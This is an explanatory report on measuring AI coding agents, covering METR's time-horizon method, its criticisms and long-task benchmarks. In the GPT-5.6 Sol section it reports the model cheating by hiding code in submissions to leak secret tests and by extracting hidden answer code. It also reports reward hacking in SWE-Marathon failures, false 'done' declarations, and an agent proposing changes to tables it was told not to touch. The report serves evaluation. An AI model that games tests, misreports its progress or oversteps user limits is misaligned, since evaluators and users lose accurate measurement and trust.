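On 28 October 2026, under version 2.0, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at maximum effort scored about 62. Devin Fusion, which combined Opus 5.5 with GPT-6 Luna, also scored 62, and Copilot Fusion scored 60. Each score has a standard error of up to 3 points, so the two-point gap is weak evidence that Copilot Fusion is worse.

The agents differ much more in cost than in score. Artificial Analysis put Copilot Fusion at $5.59 per task, Devin Fusion at $8.00 and Claude Code at $11.42. For a buyer whose work resembles the tasks in the index, cost is a better basis for choosing between them than score.

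These results predate version 2.1 of the index and the models Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two models ranked first and second in the company's general index on 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). They are likely to do well as coding agents too, but coding tasks make up only a quarter of the general index.

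## How scores are converted into task length

The organisation METR converts benchmark results into human working time. This shows readers how large a job an agent can handle, which they can't tell from an index score of 62. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, called a time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

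The conversion works only if the time people need for a task predicts how often agents succeed at it, as it does on METR's tasks. When METR announced the paper, it suggested that agents have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out the individual steps.

### Timing people and agents

METR's suite consists of self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of these tasks. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to finish as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the task counts as a two-hour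 task (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), whereas the ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of human attempts at only about four per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the version they studied, METR had no valid measurement of how long people took and used an expert's estimate instead.

METR then tests the agent on a small practice set to choose a suitable harness, and runs it six times on every task in the main suite. Each run passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, and METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated. Like a resolve rate, the resulting horizon describes an agent variant, not a model alone.

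### From pass rates to hours

The next step is to fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. METR uses a logistic curve, which falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that METR fits to each agent's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 1 ÷ 2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so each doubling of the task length multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, 2^β. Going from 10 minutes to 20 therefore has the same effect as going from 10 hours to 20.

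METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

To find the task length for another success rate p, METR rearranges the formula:

task length = h × (1 ÷ p − 1)^(1 ÷ β)

For an 80% success rate, the first bracket is 1 ÷ 4. Three invented agents, all with a 50% horizon of four hours, show how much depends on the slope:

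| Slope β | 80% horizon | Chance on a one-hour task | Chance on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 minutes | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 1 hour | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 94% | 6% |

Someone who delegates one-hour jobs would much prefer the third agent, although all three have the same headline figure.

GPT-5's slope was fairly shallow. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) gives METR's estimates of its 50% horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. Their ratio of about 5.5 implies a slope of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If the slope were twice as steep and the 50% horizon were the same, the 80% horizon would be just under an hour.

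The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. One of the method's main authors explained why in a January post for METR (2026). Measuring them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than the whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

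The 80% horizon is read from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, and two numbers describe that whole curve, so the two horizons are not independent measurements. In a March 2026 test, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. In the real results, Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks. Under a logistic curve, such failures are extremely unlikely unless the slope is shallow, and a shallow curve also falls slowly at the long end, where there are few tasks to constrain it. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon.

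### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long an agent can keep working. METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less.

An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to succeed in about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate can vary from task to task. METR looked at GPT-5's runs on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was thus somewhere between an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others, and an agent that has an even chance on every task. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each task in the mixed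 third, it would succeed three times in a row on about 37.5% of the whole set. An agent with an even chance on every task would do so on only 12.5%.

Other agents were fairly consistent too. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs on a task either all passed or all failed. If the outcome of each run had depended only on METR's curve and luck, the figure would have been about 60%. A team can therefore learn from experience which two-hour jobs its agent can do, but it can't use the horizon to identify them beforehand.

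The two hours are also how long the work would take somebody new to the project. METR compares the people it times to a new hire or a freelance contractor. For example, a developer who wrote a shop's billing code might fix a fault in it in an hour, while a competent newcomer would need six. The six hours are the better figure to compare with an agent's horizon. So an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

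METR does not count a series of short, independent tasks as one long task. It would treat 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Finally, the horizon applies only to the kind of task in the suite. METR found that horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. For some kinds of work, task length may not predict success. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI found that models were no less likely to succeed at jobs that paid more, although pay should be a reasonable guide to how long a job takes an engineer.

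### The growth of the suite

On the original suite of 170 tasks, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached a horizon of 56 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced that suite in January 2026, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
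| Of these, tasks with human timings | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The models had not changed, but GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half and GPT-5's rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time from 165 days to 131 and raising growth from about 4.6 times a year to about 6.9. METR had also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the difference in results to the new tasks and random variation. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The old and new suites also overlap heavily, with 155 tasks in common according to *Within-task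 hazards of AI agents* (2026).

The new suite then started to become too easy for the best models. A 50% horizon is well defined only if the suite has enough tasks that the agent usually fails, and none of METR's tasks took longer than about 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The new estimate came within weeks and made that prediction look much too low, although Cotra did not take the exact figure literally.

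On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

The next difficulty was cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

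The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose an agent attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester discards the cheating runs. The agent's 50% horizon is shorter than these tasks at the 30% rate, but longer at the other two, in a range where the suite has few tasks or none. Leaving out the cheating runs also removed all of METR's data on several informative long tasks, which is why that interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than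 five years of full-time work.

For someone who wants the task done as specified, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three figures. It may understate what the model could do, since an agent that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 still solved most SWE-bench Pro tasks after Jain blocked its access to known fixes. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compared the 11.3 hours with Claude Opus 4.6's result and ranked GPT-5.6 below Claude Mythos, but the wide intervals make any such ranking doubtful.

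METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

### The November 2026 update

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to MIT Technology Review's account of the results, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

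In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The gap may come from how companies train models. A program can check code or a mathematical answer at once, so developers can give a model huge numbers of graded attempts. They can't easily do that for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Two tasks are too few to show how large the gap is, and neither resembles ordinary programming, but they are a reason not to apply a horizon measured on automatically checked tasks to a job such as deciding how to redesign a system.

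Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already very large in practice. Naam compared horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's.

Forecasters estimated the horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of a model's ability, so the comparison does not directly test METR's results. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. The direction of the gap still fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messier tasks, but the exact multiples are much less certain.

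### Errors in the human times

Errors in the human times carry over into every horizon. METR estimated in March 2026 that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from a task the contributor had written. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

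Random errors of this kind probably make the best agents look better than they are. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have times that are too high, so an agent that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a suite without noise. This lowered Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out that the noise had made no difference.

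By contrast, METR's choice to leave out people's failed attempts lowers the figures. Somebody who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included the failed attempts, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

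ErnestScribbler also considered a systematic error: METR may have happened to hire people who are consistently faster or slower than others. An error as large as the typical difference between individuals would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time is much more stable, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same number doesn't affect it. If one model has a horizon of one hour and a later model has a horizon of four hours, the horizon has doubled twice. Dividing both by 2.3 gives 26 minutes and 1 hour 44 minutes, which are still two doublings apart.

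However, an error that grows with task length could distort the trend. Stronger engineers may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR. The lengths of nearly all tasks of eight hours or more are also estimates, not timings, so the apparent acceleration since 2024 is less certain than the growth since 2019.

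### The choice of tasks and curve

METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the 34 tasks with public descriptions, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

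The shape of the curve matters less but still affects the figures. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

The standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian fitted two alternatives to METR's results from 26 models. Both let the line bend, and one also gave each task its own difficulty. Both predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures, though often by small margins.

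Their curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range, tasks that take people much longer are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

The corrections are largest for models of the GPT-4 era, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the new curves nearly match the old one. But the straight line may not continue beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks then covered, and another flat stretch there could make a modest improvement look dramatic.

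In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis makes the broader objection that no existing measure guarantees that equal steps represent equal gains in ability. On this view, METR's chart can show that the horizon is growing exponentially in hours, but not that ability is growing exponentially.

### What survives the criticism

None of these reanalyses overturns the exponential growth in measured horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute it, and ErnestScribbler's changes barely affect its pace. How long it will continue is uncertain. Moss fitted four different growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

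The broad ranking of models also changes little when scores are calculated differently. Nguyen and Fithian calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be more reliable as a ranking of models by ability than as a table of hours. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical puzzles and found that a curve of a different shape ranked the models in much the same order.

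Even when models have attempted the same tasks, METR sees little point in caring about small gaps between them, such as whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. But the gap between 3.6 minutes for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 is far too large for any of these errors to explain.

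## Why long tasks fail more often than short ones

METR's curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain the fall. The simplest explanation is that a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and every step has to be right, its chance of completing n steps is:

chance of success = p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a task of 100 dependent steps only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. Small differences in reliability per step therefore make a large difference to how long a task an agent can complete. An agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 steps at 99.9%.

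This formula leaves out repair. Coding agents run tests and fix many of their own mistakes, and if an agent catches and fixes a share r of its errors, only the rest can spoil the task:

chance of success = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − r))^n

If the 99% agent fixes 80% of its errors, only 0.2% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes 100 steps about 82% of the time. An agent that made a fifth as many errors and fixed none of them would do equally well.

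Both formulas assume that every step has the same error rate and that one error doesn't make another more likely. Neither assumption is realistic for programming. Renaming a variable is easier than designing a database, and an agent that misunderstands the request may get twenty steps wrong for the same reason. If errors cluster in some tasks, an agent will complete more tasks than the formulas predict from its average error rate.

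### The half-life model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the idea of compounding to METR's data. Ord's model assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute of work that the task would take a person, however the work divides into steps. Success then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon h is the agent's half-life:

chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

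An agent with a half-life of one working day would have a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its half-life, or 50% horizon, and that its 99% horizon is about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so its 80% horizon should have been about 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. The fit is worse for GPT-5, for which the model predicts 44 minutes and METR estimated 25. Neither comparison is decisive, because METR's 80% horizons depend on the curve it chose.

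People's results fit the model less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, but noted that combining people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

Later analyses found that the failure rate seemed to fall during a task for AI agents too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that Ord therefore gave up the constant rate in 2026, and argues that a falling rate doesn't follow from the data either. Suppose that half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent completes 55% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would complete 30% of four-hour tasks (55% squared). It actually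 completes 38%, because nearly all of its successes at that length are on easy tasks. So the failure rate seems to fall as the work goes on, even though it is constant within every task.

Repeated runs give more evidence about how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate stays constant throughout every task, succeeding four times in a row on a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once on a similar four-hour task. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row would then be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. *Within-task hazards* cites an analysis of METR's runs that found it to be only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what the earlier curves suggested.

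That reading assumes that the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. *Within-task hazards* tested a version of this assumption in four experiments on a synthetic task with two openly available models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy even on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of data in the long version's prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, and METR's results can't show whether agents get more or less error-prone as they work.

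### What long tests add to short ones

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, July 2026) proposes measuring compounding directly and then looking at what remains. The paper describes a method and contains no new runs. It starts from three reasons why a longer task might fail more often: there are more steps to get right, the individual steps are harder, or the agent's earlier work makes later steps harder. A falling success rate alone doesn't show which of these is responsible.

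Their method is to divide a long task into stages that a tester can check separately. The tester runs the agent on each stage from a clean starting point and multiplies the success rates to predict how often it should complete the whole task. The same agent then attempts the whole task without interruption. The difference between prediction and result is the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success ÷ observed success)

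For example, an agent that makes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.4, and the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as compounding predicts. A residual of zero would mean that compounding is enough to explain the result. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better on the whole task than compounding predicts, perhaps because it can go back and fix its mistakes.

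The residual doesn't identify the cause of a shortfall, and it depends on how the tester sets up the stages. A clean starting point shows the agent how to divide up the work, and the agent may get more total time for four separate stages than for one long run. Peng and colleagues found no study that carries out the whole procedure, but they discuss two that compare clean and inherited starting points.

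The first, ChainSWE, has 304 bugs from 54 projects, arranged in 100 chains. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Simple compounding can't explain this drop, because these are success rates for individual bugs. In one setting, agents failed 663 times on later bugs in a chain. In 318 of those cases, nearly half, the same agent could fix the bug when it started from correct code, so the failure depended on the state in which the agent had left the project.

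The second study, SWE-Milestone, divides the development of seven projects into 98 milestones. Agents scored around 80% or higher when they attempted milestones separately, but no higher than 38.0% when they worked continuously on one codebase. This gap is harder to interpret because nobody has used the separate scores to predict the continuous one.

### Where runs break

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues made short tasks longer in a controlled way, either by adding necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or by combining several independent tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and collected more than 3,100 runs. None of the four areas involves working on a code repository.

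They report that success declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply, though on websites and with robots the drop came after very few additions. If the error rate were constant, the largest losses would come at the beginning. The sharp drop therefore suggests that something besides compounding errors is involved, but the evidence is weak because each addition could bring a different number of steps.

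A language model then sorted the failed runs into seven types. Nearly three-quarters of the failures arose during the work, from bad plans, misread instructions, missed changes in the environment or accumulated errors. The rest involved forgotten constraints, limited memory or false assumptions. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgetting become the main causes of failure as tasks get longer, and that better base models alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

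That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The judge agreed well with one human annotator on 40 failed runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), but two human annotators agreed less well with each other (0.61). Peng and colleagues object that labels assigned after a failure describe it without showing what caused it. The study also doesn't use results on short tasks to predict how often long ones should fail, so it can't show how many of the failures compounding alone would have produced.

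### Suites of long programming tasks

Several suites from 2026 test long programming work directly. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 projects estimated to take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, in a different programming language. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 version upgrades from open-source projects. The agent receives the old version and a list of features to add, typically five. The developers' own changes covered a median of about 3,700 lines in 51 files.

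*LoopsBench* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) contains 112 tasks built from university assignments, sequences of pull requests and series of research papers. Each task is a graph of smaller units, some of which depend on others. A unit's tests count only once everything it depends on works, and they keep running afterwards to catch later changes that break the unit. *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun et al., 2026) contains 20 tasks chosen from university assignments and real workflows, with an average expert time of more than 1,000 minutes.

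Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built the remaining two suites. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* has 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a program that detects extreme weather in climate data, and gives credit for completed subtasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* fixes those tasks, adds 31 more and doubles the time limit to three hours.

| Suite | Date (2026) | Tasks | Best result | Model and harness |
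|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCLI-Bench | February | 20 | 16.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code |
| RoadmapBench | May | 115 | 39.1% | Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands |
| SWE-Marathon | June | 20 | Under 30% | Best of 13 variants, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | July | 46 | 28.3% | Grok 4.5 in Terminus-2 |
| LoopsBench | August | 112 | 25.0% | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, restarted for unfinished work |
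| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | October | 77 | 48.1% | GPT-6 Astra in Terminus-2 |

In the two Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench figures, a task counts as solved if the agent earned at least 95% of the credit. The other suites require every check to pass.

As with Harbor-Index, some of these scores are low partly because the benchmarks' creators chose hard tasks. Feng and colleagues, for example, discarded the many assignments that Codex could already do. Comparing tasks within one benchmark is more informative. On RoadmapBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 43% of the upgrades that touched the fewest files and 8% of those that touched the most. Claude's rate fell less steeply, from 48% to 19%.

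Part of that decline is probably because the work is harder, not just because there is more of it. Xu and colleagues found that agents passed 64% of the subtasks that fixed a bug but only 36% of those that created a new component. An agent's success rate on bug fixes is therefore a poor predictor of its success on a version upgrade, even after adjusting for the number of subtasks.

### Inherited mistakes and lost context

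ChainSWE's results suggest that mistakes left in the code make later work harder. Mistakes in the conversation can have a similar effect. In a synthetic experiment described by Peng and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues (2026) gave models histories with the same format but different numbers of errors, then tested them on the same step. The models did worse when the history contained more errors.

An agent can also start work before the parts it relies on are ready. On LoopsBench, the agents' written plans left out many dependencies between units. Claude Code's plans scored 0.71, Codex's 0.67 and mini-SWE-agent's 0.27, where 1 means a plan contains exactly the right dependencies. Claude Code and Codex also tended to plan for more parallel work than the dependencies allowed.

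Harnesses' summaries of long histories may also do harm. In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 runs in which Terminus-2 had summarised its history succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the runs in which it hadn't. At that 8.9% rate, about six of the 71 would have succeeded. But the summaries may not have caused the failures, because an agent that is already stuck works for longer and is more likely to need one. Separating the two explanations would require an experiment in which the harness summarises the history in some runs and not in others.

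Results from LoopsBench suggest that starting with a fresh context isn't harmful in itself. A Claude Code feature called dynamic workflows, which gives parts of the work to separate workers, used about 98 contexts per run and resolved 24.1% of its tasks. A simpler method called Ralph, which restarts the agent on whatever remains, used about 13 and resolved 7.8%. The methods differ in many other ways, but an agent can evidently change contexts often and still get a good result.

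Agents also become repetitive. Desai and colleagues recorded one run with 877 identical tool calls in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of the runs with the least repetition of this kind and 3.2% of those with the most. Here too, the repetition may be a result of being stuck rather than the cause.

### Forgotten instructions and decaying code

An agent can fail to follow an instruction that is still in its context. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent never to touch a database's payment tables. Much later, during a clean-up, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables. A larger context window would not have helped, because the instruction was still in the conversation, but a harness that repeated it before each change to the database might have.

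Planning seems to be part of the problem too. On LongCLI-Bench, agents improved only a little when they could see their test results and try again, and considerably more when they were given a plan written by a person. Because Feng and colleagues changed the conditions themselves, this result is better evidence about a cause than a count of failure types. But the plan also gave the agents extra information, so the improvement doesn't show that they had drifted from a good plan of their own.

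Another common failure is breaking something that used to work. In LongCLI-Bench, agents passed an average of more than 98% of the checks on existing features, but they passed all of them in only 70% to 88% of cases. The average hides these failures because one broken feature among dozens barely lowers it.

Code can also get worse without failing a test. SlopCodeBench, which Peng and colleagues also discuss, has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The code's structure deteriorated in 77% of runs, its verbosity increased in 75.5%, and no agent completed any of the 36 problems. The study didn't compare these results with agents extending clean code, so it doesn't show how much the worsening code contributed to the failures.

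On LoopsBench, patches for completed units were 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as the reference solutions, depending on the harness. Claude Code later broke 7.1% of the work it had completed, while mini-SWE-agent broke 0.2%. Mini-SWE-agent had completed far less and so had less to break, so its lower rate doesn't show that it was more careful.

An agent's work can improve over a few hours. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 grades the work every 30 minutes on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average credit rose from 0.29 after half an hour to 0.43 at the end. After the first half hour, 267 runs gained more than 0.05. Only 65 finished more than 0.05 below their level at 30 or 60 minutes, mostly in games and puzzles where a bad move can't be undone.

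### Stopping too soon and running out of time

LoopsBench provides the clearest evidence that agents stop too soon. It tested the same agents with and without an outer program that restarted them to work on unfinished parts of a task. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 19 of the 112 tasks (17.0%) without restarts and 28 (25.0%) with them. Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 14.3% to 21.4%. About a third of each agent's successes with restarts therefore depended on the outer program detecting that work remained.

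Agents often fail long tasks because they run out of time. In the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 79% of unsuccessful runs were still going when the 90-minute limit expired, and 19% ended because the agent had stopped. In 14 of the runs that ended early, the agent had already earned at least 75% of the credit, often with plenty of time left.

In version 2.0, the harness instead checks the work when an agent declares that it is done, and lets the run continue if the work fails. Of these declarations, 92% came from runs that never passed. GPT-6 Astra typically declared itself done after 7 minutes, but its successful runs took a median of 24 minutes, so many of its solutions probably came after a false declaration. A developer's agent usually has no hidden verifier to correct it, so it would probably solve fewer of these tasks.

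Weak checking also appears in most of SWE-Marathon's failures. GPT-5.5 classified 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent gave up or stopped early | 7.6% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 4.0% |

Poor checking is rarely the main cause of failure, but it contributed to nearly all the failures. In 524 of the 526 runs, the judge saw signs that the agent had not tested its work properly. According to the repair formula, even a modest share of uncaught errors is enough to spoil the result of a long task.

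Long failures are also expensive. Li and colleagues estimate that GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 per task it solved and $664 per task it didn't. Each step resends a growing history, so about half of all spending across the 15 models went on the third hour, which produced about a fifth of the solutions. The estimates use list prices without the usual discount for repeated text, so the real difference is probably smaller. Stopping a run that has made no progress for an hour would still save money.

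### All-or-nothing grading

Part of the gap in success rates between long and short tasks comes from how testers score partly finished work. On RoadmapBench, Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 39.1% of the upgrades, but its average completion score, which gives credit for each finished subtask, was 69.2%.

Simple compounding describes this suite poorly. If every upgrade had five subtasks and the agent had an independent 69.2% chance of completing each, it would complete all five only 16% of the time. The agent actually completed every subtask in an upgrade more than twice as often. Its successes were clustered, with some upgrades going well from beginning to end and others going badly. Multiplying average success rates can therefore underestimate how well an agent handles long tasks, which is why Peng and colleagues want testers to make a separate prediction for each task.

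The first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench shows how much partial progress a pass-or-fail score can leave out. Of 782 runs by 17 models, 50 earned at least 95% of the credit and 241 earned almost nothing. The other 491 (62.8%) made some progress, but pass-or-fail grading would count them as failures, just like the runs that earned almost nothing. In version 2.0, the same work on 30 tasks averaged 0.22 with pass-or-fail grading and 0.65 with partial credit.

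How far agents usually get varies by suite. Feng and colleagues report that most tasks in LongCLI-Bench stall before 30% completion, whereas agents on RoadmapBench often finish several features before they fail. RoadmapBench specifies which functions to write and how they should behave, which probably makes the early stages easier. LongCLI-Bench also tested somewhat older models and excluded the assignments on which Codex did well.

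Partial credit is the better guide for a developer who plans to finish the upgrade anyway, because having three of the five features working may save them days.

### How fast the scores are rising

Scores on long tasks have risen quickly, in line with the growth in METR's time horizons. On LoopsBench, with restarts, Codex resolved 8.0% of the tasks using GPT-5, 13.4% using GPT-5.2 and 21.4% using GPT-5.5, models released less than a year apart. In Claude Code, the rate rose from 7.1% using Claude Sonnet 4 to 25.0% using Opus 4.7, although Opus is also a larger type of model than Sonnet.

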